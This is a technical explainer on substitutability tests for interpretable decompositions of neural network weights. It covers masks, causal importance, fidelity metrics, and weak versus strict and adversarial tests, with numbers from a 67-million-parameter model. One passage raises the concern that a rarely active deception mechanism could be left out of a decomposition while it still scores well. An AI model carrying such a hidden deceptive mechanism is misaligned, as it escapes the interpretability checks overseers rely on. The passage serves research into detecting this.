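# Substitutability tests for interpretable decompositions of neural network weights

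## What a weight decomposition is and what it means to substitute its parts

A trained neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are arranged in large tables of numbers called matrices. A weight decomposition splits each matrix into a sum of simpler matrices, in the hope that each one does a single job that a person can understand. A substitutability test replaces the original weights with a selection of these simpler matrices and compares the altered network's behaviour with the original's. If the two networks behave differently, the selection lacks something that the original network uses, or the decomposition contains parts that do not exist in that network. If they behave alike, the decomposition has passed one necessary check.

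Substitutability tests belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can follow. The target model is the original trained network. The substituted model is the same network after a selection of the decomposition's parts replaces some or all of its weight matrices.

### Why neurons and heads are poor units

The networks are mostly transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a list of numbers, the activation vector, at each token position. Its layers multiply this vector by weight matrices and apply simple nonlinear functions in between. An attention layer moves information between positions. It has four matrices (query, key, value and output), each divided into parallel slices called attention heads. An MLP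 (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. Its first matrix maps the vector to a larger set of neurons, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron, and a second matrix maps the result back to the original size. The weights stay fixed across inputs and, together with the nonlinear functions, compute the activations, which change with every input.

Neurons and attention heads look like natural parts to study because the architecture already separates them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate. But it is needlessly long, and its units are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds in several unrelated contexts. One cause is superposition, in which a network can run more computations than it has neurons by letting them overlap.

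Heads have a similar defect. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a small language model in which one head directs most of its attention to the preceding token. Several other heads also give that token substantial attention, and the parts of the query and key matrices that seem to drive the behaviour have sizeable weights in more than one head. An analyst would normally label the first head the "previous token head", but an explanation limited to that head would leave out part of the mechanism.

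### A matrix as a sum of rank-one parts

The simplest matrix that does anything has rank one. It reads one direction, in the sense that it measures how much of a fixed pattern v the incoming vector contains, and it writes that amount of another fixed pattern u to its output. Nothing else about the input affects the result. Bushnaq and colleagues call each rank-one term a subcomponent, and they write a weight matrix W as

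W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

Here C is the number of subcomponents, and Δ is what remains of W after subtracting all of them (the papers call it the delta-component). This remainder can have any rank, and training pushes it towards zero. C may exceed the number of rows and columns in the matrix, which matters because of superposition. A matrix with 768 rows can take part in more than 768 overlapping computations, and a decomposition limited to 768 terms could not separate them.

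For example, we can split the two-by-two matrix W with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) into two subcomponents and a small remainder.

| Part | Reads | Writes | Rows of the matrix | Output for input (2, 0) | Output for input (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subcomponent A | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, 0) and (1, 0) | (6, 2) | (6, 2) |
| Subcomponent B | (0, 1) | (1, 2.9) | (0, 1) and (0, 2.9) | (0, 0) | (1, 2.9) |
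| Remainder | – | – | (0, 0) and (0, 0.1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.1) |
| Sum, equal to W | – | – | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | (6, 2) | (7, 5) |

On the input (2, 0), subcomponent A produces the whole output. Subcomponent B reads the second coordinate, which is zero, so it outputs zero and removing it changes nothing. On the input (2, 1), both subcomponents are necessary.

W can also be split into two other rank-one matrices, one with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and the other with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For the input (2, 0), they give (4, 4) and (2, −2), so the correct output of (6, 2) now requires both. For the input (1, 1), the first matrix gives the correct output of (4, 4) by itself and the second gives zero, whereas the original split needs both A and B. W alone doesn't determine which split describes the network better, because that depends on the inputs the network receives and on what later layers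 do with the outputs.

Some mechanisms need more than one rank-one term, or terms in several matrices. Researchers group these terms, called subcomponents, into a component, which is meant to represent one whole mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues wrote a clustering algorithm to do this, but they seldom used it because they found single subcomponents interpretable enough.

### Causal importance and the mask

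A language model's weights may encode that Paris is the capital of France, an example from *Paper Summary*, Goodfire's short account of the 2026 work, which several people at the company co-wrote. On a prompt unrelated to France, removing that knowledge from the weights should not harm the prediction. Removing a part of the weights in this way, wholly or partly, is called an ablation.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, quantified the idea by giving each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on a given input. A value of 0 means the subcomponent can be partly or fully removed, and 1 means it must be kept at full strength. Causal importance differs from how strongly a subcomponent responds to the activations. A subcomponent may respond strongly and write a large output but still have low causal importance because a later layer cancels the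 effect.

The substituted model multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m, where

m = g + (1 − g)r

and r is any number from 0 to 1. Causal importance sets the lowest value that the mask may take, and r sets how far above that floor it lies.

| Causal importance g | Mask | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | m = r | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | m = 0.5 + 0.5r | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | m = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

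An unimportant subcomponent can thus take any strength between absent and full. One with importance 0.5 can lose at most half its strength, and an important one cannot lose any. The remainder has importance 0 by definition, so it must always be removable too. With every r at 1, the masked matrix is the original W. With every r at 0, each part is at its minimum strength. Values in between give all the partial ablations that should leave the output unchanged. The tester decides separately whether to choose among them at random or search for the worst case.

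The masks, and therefore the masked matrices, differ from token to token. Suppose that the two-by-two matrix above receives the activation (2, 0) at the first token and (2, 1) at the second. At the first token, A has importance 1 and B has importance 0. Let the mask of B be 0.3 and that of the remainder 0.8. The masked matrix then has rows (3, 0.3) and (1, 0.95), which are quite different from the original rows, but its output is still (6, 2). At the second token, A and B both have importance 1. If the mask of the remainder is 0, the masked matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 2.9), and its output is (7, 4.9) instead of the original (7, 5). The error arises because the test treats the remainder as dispensable, although it contributes 0.1 to the second coordinate of the output. In a real model, the test makes this substitution at every position and in every matrix under test, and errors from one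 layer pass into the next.

Measuring g directly is infeasible because it would require running the network for every combination of ablations. Instead, a second network is trained to predict g while the subcomponents are being learned. A penalty on total importance pushes every g towards 0, while a penalty on any mismatch in the output raises g for the subcomponents that the output depends on. Without the first penalty, the predictor could assign 1 to every subcomponent, and no mask would remove anything.

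In the 2025 method, the predictor was a tiny network for each subcomponent, and its only input was the amount of v that the subcomponent had read. The 2026 method uses one eight-layer transformer that takes in the activations entering all the decomposed matrices at once. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list imply that it has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the target model. A predictor of that size could in principle do some of the computing itself, by picking the subcomponents that happen to give the right answer on each input. That computing would then be wrongly attributed to the subcomponents. This is a good reason to let r vary instead of using g itself as the mask.

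### Three properties that share one name

The literature uses the word "faithfulness" for properties that can come apart. In the two papers of 2025 it means that the parts add up to the original weights. Braun and colleagues warned in a footnote that other researchers use it for a match in behaviour, and the 2026 paper added a third sense. Separate names help:

- Parameter faithfulness: the components sum to the weights of the target model.
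- Output fidelity: the final predictions of the substituted model closely match those of the target model.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: the components do the work in the way the target model does it, so that every selection that includes the important ones gives the same output.

Parameter faithfulness is easy to achieve. The singular value decomposition, a standard procedure in linear algebra, splits any matrix into rank-one terms that add up to it exactly, without using any inputs to the network. The singular value decomposition of W is the second split above, whose first term has rows (2, 2) and (2, 2). Even subcomponents full of random numbers sum to W once the remainder is added. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their method to the singular value decomposition, except that theirs allows more terms than the rank of the matrix and shapes each term by its effects further along in the network.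 Any information about mechanisms has to come from those effects.

Requiring the parts to add up to the real weights is still useful alongside the other requirements. Different weights can produce the same behaviour, as Braun and colleagues noted, so a set of parts that only behaves correctly might have little to do with the network under study. The requirement narrows the choice of parts, though not by much.

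Requiring the components to sum to the target weights does little to constrain a decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a spurious decomposition that meets this requirement. It has a separate component for each training input, which produces the right output on that input and has importance 1 there and 0 on every other input. A filler component, with importance 0 on all inputs, makes the total equal the target weights. This decomposition reproduces every training output, but it is a lookup table.

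The two-by-two matrix can illustrate a version of this. For the input (2, 0), subcomponent A alone gives the correct output, (6, 2). For the input (2, 1), a new matrix P with rows (2.8, 1.4) and (2, 1) alone gives the correct output, (7, 5). The filler then has rows (−2.8, −0.4) and (−2, 2), so the three add up to W. But switching A back on for the input (2, 1), where its supposed importance is 0, changes the output to (13, 7). The decomposition has parameter faithfulness, and it has output fidelity for one particular selection, but it fails mechanistic faithfulness when the selection changes. In the earlier split, adding or removing B had no effect on the output for (2, 0).

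A decomposition can have all three properties without explaining the model. For example, the whole target model, taken as a single component with importance 1, satisfies all of them. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also require that as few components as possible be important on any given input (minimality) and that each component contain as little computational machinery as possible (simplicity). A substitutability test is informative only when the selection is small compared with what it replaces.

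### Substituting weights and substituting a transcoder

Transcoders are an alternative to weight decompositions. A transcoder is a wide network trained to imitate the input-output map of an MLP layer while using only a few of its units, called latents, at a time. A per-layer transcoder writes its output to one layer, and a cross-layer transcoder writes to several. Researchers can also substitute a transcoder for the MLP layer it imitates.

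For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents to replace MLP layers of 3,072 neurons. The transcoders have a different nonlinear function and use only 8 to 64 latents at a time. Such a network can compute functions that the original layer could not compute with any weights, so a good match does not show that the transcoder works the way the layer does. Masked subcomponents keep the layer's size and nonlinear functions, and every setting of the masks gives weights that the original architecture could have.

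That advantage is limited because the substituted model as a whole is not an ordinary network of the original kind. An ordinary network applies the same weights at every token position. The substituted model keeps the same architecture at each position, but a predictor outside the network chooses different weights for different positions.

Matching behaviour is also separate from readability, which researchers measure in other ways. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses an intruder test, in which a judge sees four short texts that activate a latent and one that does not, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and a higher score means that the four texts share something recognisable. The judge is usually a language model, whose scores correlated at 0.85 with those of human judges across 56 latents. For weight decompositions,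 the four texts are ones on which a subcomponent is causally important.

### From toy models to a language model

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (Braun et al., January 2025) used components as large as the whole network and estimated their importance from gradients. It succeeded on toy models but needed a lot of memory. Stochastic parameter decomposition (June 2025) introduced random masks, rank-one subcomponents and learned importance values. Adversarial parameter decomposition (April 2026) added masks chosen to do the most damage, along with a penalty on subcomponents that are important too often. It was applied to a complete language model.

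That language model is small by current standards, and it supplies much of the evidence on how such tests work in practice. It has four layers and about 67 million parameters, and Bushnaq and colleagues trained it themselves on part of the Pile, a public collection of text. Its activation vectors have 768 entries, and each attention layer has six heads. The decomposition covers the four attention matrices and two MLP matrices in each layer, 24 in total, which together hold about 28 million parameters. It leaves out the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors and vectors back into predictions, and which holds more than half of the model's parameters.

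The researchers started with 38,912 subcomponents, split equally among the layers. After training, 9,972 were alive, which they define as having a mean causal importance above one in a million. On average, 205 subcomponents have a causal importance above zero at each token position, or 2.1% of those alive. This average is usually called L0.

| Layer | Subcomponents provided | Alive | Average in use per position (L0) |
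|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| All | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

Many of the living subcomponents have roles that are easy to name. In layer 1, one in the key matrix is important on the word "it", and one in the value matrix is important on conjunctions such as "and", "or" and "but". Others are far less selective, such as the largest subcomponent in that layer's query matrix, which is important on 96.7% of tokens.

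Layer 1 stands out in the table, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that its decomposition is "somewhat pathological". Its query matrix has only 15 living subcomponents. Each has rank one, so their sum has rank 15 at most, while a trained 768-by-768 matrix would normally have a far higher rank. Most of the directions in the matrix must therefore lie in the remainder and in subcomponents that are almost never important. If the decomposition is right, nearly all of these directions can be removed on nearly every input with little effect on the model's predictions.

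## Scoring how closely the substituted model matches the original

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The target model of Bushnaq and colleagues has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, so it and the substituted model each produce a list of 50,277 probabilities per position. An output fidelity score reduces all these lists to a single number. The choice of score matters because the same substituted model can get 95% on one common measure and 12% on another.

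### Three ways to compare predictions

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the complete lists. If p is the probability of a token in the target model and q its probability in the substituted model, the divergence at one position is

D = Σ p ln(p / q)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero when the lists are identical and positive otherwise. Because of the factor p, tokens that are likely in the target model dominate the sum. D becomes large if the substituted model gives almost no probability to one of them. The opposite error, a moderate probability for a token that the target model all but excludes, costs much less. Bushnaq and colleagues use KL divergence as the measure of mismatch when they train their decomposition.

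Cross-entropy loss is −ln of the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a test text. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. The score is the substituted model's loss minus the target model's loss. This score remains in common use, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it as the main measure of fidelity.

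Top-token agreement is the share of positions at which both models give their highest probability to the same token.

The three scores can rank substitutes differently. Suppose there are three possible tokens, and A is the one that actually comes next.

| Model | A (correct) | B | C | KL divergence | Rise in loss | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – | – | – |
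| Substitute 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0 | yes |
| Substitute 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.22 | no |
| Substitute 3 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.22 | −0.47 | yes |

Substitute 2 has the lowest KL divergence but the largest rise in loss, and it is the only one whose top token differs from the target model's. Substitute 3 predicts the text better than the target model does, so its loss falls, but its probabilities are furthest from the target's. That change is an error if the aim is to find out how the target model works, though it would be an improvement if the aim were a good predictor.

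The average rise in loss would equal the KL divergence if the next tokens were sampled from the target model's own predictions. On real text the two can differ, because improvements in loss at some positions offset increases at others, whereas KL divergence is never negative at any position. In the 67-million-parameter model, random masks on all the matrices raise the loss by 0.13 nats, while random masks on only a random subset of the matrices give a KL divergence of 0.24. The two evaluations differ in their set-up, but the gap suggests that much of the change in predictions does not make the model worse at predicting text.

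Top-token agreement is easy to understand, but it discards the most information. The score can stay the same when the top token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.4, yet change when it falls from 0.51 to 0.49. Almost any substitute will also get the many nearly certain tokens right, such as the second half of a common word. Bushnaq and colleagues don't include top-token agreement in their table of results, but they do compare text generated by the target model and by the substituted model under several kinds of mask, and they judge the behaviour similar in most cases.

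### Loss recovered depends on a baseline

A rise in loss is hard to judge by itself. Many researchers therefore divide it by the damage that would follow from deleting the replaced part altogether. This practice is common in work on sparse autoencoders, which are wide networks that rebuild an activation vector from a small number of active latents. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines the score as

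loss recovered = 1 − (L_sub − L_target) / (L_zero − L_target)

L_sub is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_zero is the loss when the activation is set to zero instead. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that always outputs zero scores 0%. As *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes, a negative score means the reconstruction is worse than zeroing. The score can also exceed 100%, as with substitute 3 above. *C²R* (2026), a study of a new training penalty for autoencoders, allows for scores above 100% and reports a separate score based on KL divergence.

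The weakness of loss recovered is its denominator, the rise in loss caused by zeroing the activation. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) acknowledges that zeroing may be too harsh a baseline. The activation can instead be replaced with its average (mean ablation) or with its value on some other input (resample ablation). The damage also depends on where the replacement happens. Zeroing the residual stream, the activation vector that runs through the whole network and to which each layer adds its output, does far more harm than zeroing the output of one attention layer. For example, an autoencoder that raises the loss by 0.5 nats where zeroing raises it by 10 scores 95%. Another that raises the loss by only 0.05 where zeroing raises it by 0.2 scores 75%.

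The problem is worse when a decomposition covers the whole network. Deleting all 24 matrices of the 67-million-parameter model would leave only the embedding matrix. Because the model uses that matrix for both input and output, it would probably just predict the current token again. Almost any substitute would do better and so earn a high score.

Bushnaq objects in his forum posts (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) that readers cannot tell from loss recovered alone how good a reconstruction is. They also need the original loss and the zero baseline to work out the actual rise in loss, and papers do not always report these. Different formulas also have similar names, which adds to the confusion. The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) uses 2 − L_sub / L_target, which has no ablated baseline, and warns readers not to compare its values with those of other papers without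 converting them.

### Measuring the loss in training compute

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed a different measure: the compute needed to train a language model to the same loss as the substituted model, as a share of the compute used to train the target. Their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, replaced the residual stream at one layer of GPT-4. It scored 98.2% on loss recovered, but a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute would reach the same loss as the substituted model.

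Bushnaq and colleagues use a simpler version, which they call pretraining compute recovered. They find the point in the target model's training when its validation loss equaled that of the substituted model. The target model trained for 100,000 steps of equal size, so a score of 11.8% means that the substituted model predicts text about as well as the target did after 11,800 steps.

The substituted model with that score has a loss of 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the target model. The next table applies several scores to these two losses. The ablated baselines of 7.71 and 3.71 are assumed for illustration.

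| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in cross-entropy loss | 2.94 − 2.71 | 0.23 nats |
| Typical probability of the correct token | e^(−2.71) and e^(−2.94) | falls from 6.7% to 5.3% |
| Loss recovered, ablated baseline 7.71 | 1 − 0.23 / 5.00 | 95.4% |
| Loss recovered, ablated baseline 3.71 | 1 − 0.23 / 1.00 | 77% |
| The blog post's score | 2 − 2.94 / 2.71 | 91.5% |
| Pretraining compute recovered | position on the training curve | 11.8% |

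The two average losses do not determine the KL divergence or the top-token agreement, which require the predictions themselves.

Loss recovered is 95.4% while compute recovered is only 11.8% because the target model's loss fell quickly early in training and slowly afterwards. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,277 tokens has a loss of ln 50,277, or about 10.8 nats, and an untrained network starts near there. After 11.8% of its training compute, the target model's loss had fallen to 2.94, which was about 97% of its total improvement. The remaining 88% of the compute lowered the loss by another 0.23 nats. Those 0.23 nats count for little in loss recovered, which measures distance from a badly broken model, but for much more in compute recovered, which weights them by the compute needed to achieve them. They may include much of what an interpretability researcher wants to explain, since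 early training mostly teaches a model common words and short phrases.

Reading compute recovered from the target's own training curve gives a more generous score than the definition that Gao and colleagues gave. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, usually falls towards the end of training, and the loss falls with it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) found this effect large enough to run a separate final decay from each checkpoint before comparing losses. The 67-million-parameter model's learning rate fell gradually to a tenth of its peak, but at step 11,800 it was still close to the peak. A shorter training run with its own complete schedule would probably reach a loss of 2.94 with less than 11.8% of the compute.

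### Results for the 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues measured the loss under six mask settings, always excluding the remainder, so the figures show how well the subcomponents perform without it. In the table, g is again the causal importance.

| Mask on each subcomponent | What the setting tests | Loss | Rise | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (target model) | – | 2.71 | – | 100% |
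| Always 1 | Whether the subcomponents add up to the working weights | 2.72 | 0.01 | 82.4% |
| Random, between g and 1 | Whether weakening the less important parts is harmless on average | 2.84 | 0.13 | 26.9% |
| 1 if g is above 0, otherwise 0 | Whether the parts with any importance are enough alone | 2.94 | 0.23 | 11.8% |
| 1 if g is above 0.1, otherwise 0 | Whether parts of very slight importance matter | 2.95 | 0.24 | 11.3% |
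| Equal to g | Whether every part can drop to its lowest permitted strength | 2.99 | 0.28 | 9.4% |
| 1 if g is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | Whether the most important parts are enough alone | 3.02 | 0.31 | 8.0% |

The 82.4% score was measured with every mask at 1, so only the remainder was missing. It shows that the remainder does little when everything else is present. It isn't evidence that the decomposition found mechanisms, because a full singular value decomposition would score 100%.

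The random masks come next at 26.9%. They remove less than rounding does, since on average they leave half the strength of each subcomponent with importance 0, but they are a more informative test because the importance predictor cannot predict which combination will remain.

The row for importances above 0 corresponds most directly to the claim that about 205 subcomponents per position account for the model's behaviour. With those subcomponents at full strength and all others removed, the loss is 2.94. Raising the threshold to 0.1 increases the loss by only 0.01, and Bushnaq and colleagues use this to justify ignoring very small importance values when they judge how readable the subcomponents are.

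Using the importances directly as masks gives a higher loss than rounding them at the 0.1 threshold. A subcomponent with importance 0.3 then runs at 30% strength instead of full strength. These mask values are within the range the decomposition permits, so the rise of 0.28 nats is evidence against its classification of what is dispensable.

The threshold of 0.5 goes outside that range. It deletes a subcomponent with importance 0.4, which should lose at most 60% of its strength. We should therefore expect some damage, and the 3.02 mainly shows that the middling importance values matter somewhat. The 0.1 threshold breaks the same rule, but only slightly.

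The rows also show part of the training curve. An increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.72 lowers the compute figure by 17.6 percentage points, while an increase from 2.94 to 2.95 lowers it by half a point. Two decompositions that both score around 10% may therefore differ noticeably in loss, while two that score 80% and 95% may have almost the same loss.

### Comparing the score across models

Bushnaq and colleagues describe their 8% to 27% as comparing favourably with the 10% for GPT-4, since they replaced matrices throughout the model while Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer. They note in a footnote that the comparison assumes both target models were similarly close to compute-optimal, meaning that their training used compute about equally efficiently.

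That assumption is doubtful. The stated batch size, text length and number of steps imply that the 67-million-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, or nearly 800 per parameter. A common rule of thumb puts the efficient ratio near 20. Training so far beyond that point makes the curve very flat, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large drop in equivalent compute. This lowers the small model's score, while reading the score from the target's own curve raises it. Because GPT-4's training details are not public, we can't tell how these effects balance in a comparison with it, so the comparison does not show which method reconstructs its target better.

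This score is still rarely used. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports a close equivalent for Pythia 160M, a public model with 160 million parameters and saved training checkpoints. Replacing one MLP layer with a transcoder raised the loss to that of a checkpoint trained on 25% of the data. Using an autoencoder on the residual stream at the same layer raised it further, to that of a checkpoint trained on about 10% of the data.

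Paulo and Belrose then had another language model predict each transcoder latent's activity from a written explanation of it. When these predictions replaced the real activity, the loss matched that of a checkpoint 10–15% of the way through training. Setting the MLP's output to zero gave a similar result. Deleting a whole MLP layer can therefore give a compute score of 10% or more, while the same deletion by definition scores 0% on loss recovered. This makes a compute score of 10% hard to interpret without knowing the score for deletion. The estimates are also rough, because the checkpoints' loss on the prompts they used did not fall steadily during training.

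### Failures that an average conceals

All these scores are usually averages over many tokens, so they can stay low even when the substituted model fails completely on a few. If the substituted model matches the original on 999 tokens out of 1,000 and its loss is 10 nats too high on the other one, the average loss rises by 0.01 nats, the same as in the row with all masks at 1. If the failure occurs once in 10,000 tokens, the average rises by 0.001 nats, which disappears when the loss is rounded to two decimal places.

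A small gap in average loss can come from a weakness on one specific kind of text. In *Patterning* (2026), researchers retrained a small language model on altered data to change one of its internal structures, and the new model had a slightly higher loss than the original on ordinary text. When they removed runs of consecutive spacing tokens from the test text, the two losses became nearly identical, which showed that most of the gap came from those runs.

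Rare failures matter more if the inputs that cause them later become common. In an Alignment Forum discussion of the work by Bushnaq and colleagues, a commenter worried about mechanisms, such as one for deception, that are active on perhaps one token in 10,000 during pretraining but much more often after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Removing such a mechanism would hardly change the average loss on pretraining text, so a decomposition could leave it out and still score well.

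A median can reflect large errors even less than an average does. Paulo and Belrose report the median change in loss because a small number of very large changes made the distribution heavy-tailed. The median is a sensible summary of a typical token, but it doesn't show how the substitute does on its worst tokens. High percentiles of the per-token KL divergence would show how large the worst errors are, and separate averages for code, numbers, rare words and other kinds of text would help show where they occur.

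### What to report with a score

To calculate the rise in loss, the reader needs at least the losses of the target model and the substituted model on the same text, and a description of that text. For loss recovered, the reader also needs the ablated loss, where the ablation was made, and whether the activation was replaced with zero, its mean or a value from another input. For compute recovered, the reader needs the training curve, the learning-rate schedule, the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, and the score that deletion alone would get.

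Evaluating a weight decomposition also requires the loss with all masks at 1 and the KL divergence. The first distinguishes damage caused by omitting the remainder from damage caused by the masks. The second is needed because a substitute can match the target's loss while making different predictions. Two decimal places are too few for losses close to the target's, since losses printed as 2.71 and 2.72 could differ by almost nothing or by nearly 0.02, and that range corresponds to a large part of the compute on this model's training curve.

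## Removing the unimportant parts in every combination

In the 67-million-parameter model, about 205 of the 9,972 living subcomponents have any causal importance at a given token position, so according to the decomposition, the other 9,770 or so can be removed there. A decomposition can pass a test that removes all of them together but fail badly when only some are removed.

### The weak test and the strict test

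The weak test removes every unimportant part at once and compares the output with the target model's. In the mask formula m = g + (1 − g)r, this means setting every r to 0, so there is only one set of weights to check for each input.

The strict test lets r take any value independently for each part. A decomposition passes only if the output stays the same no matter which unimportant parts the tester removes, and how much of each. Because parts can be partly removed, there are infinitely many combinations. Even if each of the 9,770 parts could only be present or absent, the number of combinations at one token position would have more than 2,900 digits.

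Braun and colleagues define both tests in an appendix to their paper on attribution-based decomposition. Under the first definition, the remaining components are inactive if a network built from only the few most used ones gives the same output as the target. Under the stricter definition, active components stay at full strength while each inactive component is reduced from full strength to zero. An inactive component's strength may never increase along the way, but each one can follow its own path, so together the paths cover every combination of full strength, partial strength and complete removal. The output must match the target's at every point on these paths.

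Testing every combination directly would take far too many runs of the network. Braun and colleagues estimated importance from gradients, which give the effect of a very small change in each weight. That effect can differ greatly from the effect of removing a part completely. For example, when one attention score dominates the others, a small change in the scores would barely affect where the model attends, but a large change would affect it substantially.

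The stochastic method replaced the gradients with actual removals. In describing that method, Bushnaq and colleagues restated the strict condition as equal outputs for every r between 0 and 1. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues adopted it as their definition of mechanistic faithfulness.

### Two parts that cancel

Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a token's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) and another subtracts 5. The target model gives this token a probability of 1%.

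| Mask on the +5 part | Mask on the −5 part | Net change in logit | Probability of the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | +2.5 | 11% |
| 1 | 0 | +5 | 60% |
| 0 | 1 | −5 | 0.007% |

The weak test checks only the second row, so it allows the decomposition to give both parts an importance of 0. Under the strict test, both parts are important because removing either one alone changes the prediction. The strict test's result is more useful because the two parts have opposing effects on this input, and an explanation that leaves out both could not predict what happens when someone edits one of them.

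*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a similar case in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. One transcoder latent responds strongly only to newline tokens, although its largest positive incoming weights come from token positions. Position reaches the latent by two paths, one direct and one through attention, and their contributions are strongly anti-correlated and add up to a roughly constant value. Removing only one path would make the latent depend on position.

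The result also depends on what counts as one part. If the +5 and −5 subcomponents were grouped into one component with a shared mask, they would contribute 5m − 5m = 0 at every mask value, and the strict test would class the component as unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues train on separate subcomponents and group them only afterwards, so their test is somewhat stricter than a test on whole components. They don't know whether this causes substantial problems in practice.

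### A separate component for every input

The lookup table from the first section, with one component per training input and a filler, passes the weak test perfectly. Braun and colleagues had described a version with fewer components. All but the last are expert networks, each able to do one of the target model's tasks but with weights unrelated to the target's. The last component is the difference between the target's weights and the sum of the experts' weights. For any input, a single expert can produce the right output alone.

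The output is correct when every component is switched on, because the weights are then those of the target model, and also when only the relevant expert is switched on. The decomposition fails between these extremes. Adding half of the other experts, or a third of the leftover component, produces a mixture of unrelated weights, and there is no reason to expect the correct output from it. Of the two tests, only the strict one includes these mixtures.

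A high score on the weak test is also easy to obtain by training on the masks it uses. Bushnaq and colleagues left importance masks and rounded masks out of the training objective. They write that including them would have made almost perfect scores trivial to achieve, as they found in practice. The subcomponents would then have needed to work only in the one selection that the importance predictor makes for each input. The 11.8% of pretraining compute recovered under rounded masks is therefore more informative than a much higher figure from a decomposition trained on rounded masks.

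The difference between the two tests matters for combining explanations. Suppose one set of components explains the model's output on one input and another set explains its output on a second. If the strict condition holds, the two sets together give the right output on both inputs. Components found only in the second set are unimportant on the first input, and the condition covers the case where they are kept. Researchers could then combine explanations of single prompts into an account of, say, how the model closes brackets, and combine such accounts into broader ones.

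The two-by-two matrix shows what goes wrong without the strict condition. In the original split, A and B together give the correct output on both inputs, apart from the small remainder. In the lookup version, A alone exactly explains the input (2, 0) and P alone exactly explains (2, 1), but together they give (11.6, 6) instead of (6, 2) on the first input and (13, 7) instead of (7, 5) on the second.

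### Testing with random masks

Nobody can try every combination, so a tester has to sample. The simplest way is to draw each r uniformly at random between 0 and 1, independently for every subcomponent and token position. The tester then runs the network with the resulting masks and measures the KL divergence from the target model. In training, one draw per step is enough, since Bushnaq and colleagues found that more draws made little difference.

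Random masks easily detect the cancelling pair. Drawing the two parts' mask values independently leaves a net push of about 2 in either direction, enough to multiply or divide the token's odds by more than seven. Random masks also detect the lookup table, because they switch on many irrelevant components at partial strength.

But random masks cover much less of the space than they seem to, because the average of 9,770 independent draws almost always lies within 0.01 of one half. Each random test therefore leaves the unimportant parts at about half strength on average, and in practice never comes close to removing all of them, or even all those that push the output in one direction. Random sampling would establish the strict condition if there were unlimited draws and a perfect match. In practice the draws are finite and the match is imperfect, so a low average error can hide combinations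 that cause large errors.

### Searching for the worst masks

The alternative is to look for harmful combinations deliberately. Bushnaq and colleagues use projected gradient ascent, which works as follows:

1. Take a batch of texts, and compute the target model's predictions and the causal importances.
2. Choose starting values of r for all the subcomponents and for the remainder of each matrix. The texts in the batch share these values.
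3. Run the substituted model with the resulting masks and calculate its average KL divergence from the target model.
4. Calculate the gradient, which shows how the divergence would change if each r rose slightly.
5. Move each r in the direction that increases the divergence. If a value leaves the range from 0 to 1, return it to the nearest end. This is the "projection".
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a set number of times and report the final divergence.

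The search cannot change a subcomponent with importance 1, so all the damage it finds comes from subcomponents that the decomposition classes as wholly or partly removable.

Bushnaq and colleagues evaluated the decomposition this way on 128 sequences of 512 tokens. The table's last column gives e^(−D), where D is the divergence. This is the typical factor by which the substituted model lowers the probability of tokens that are likely under the target model.

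| Search steps | KL divergence (nats) | Typical factor on the expected tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 1.35 | 0.26 |
| 80 | 3.84 | 0.02 |
| 160 | 25.3 | about 10⁻¹¹ |
| 320 | 40.2 | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

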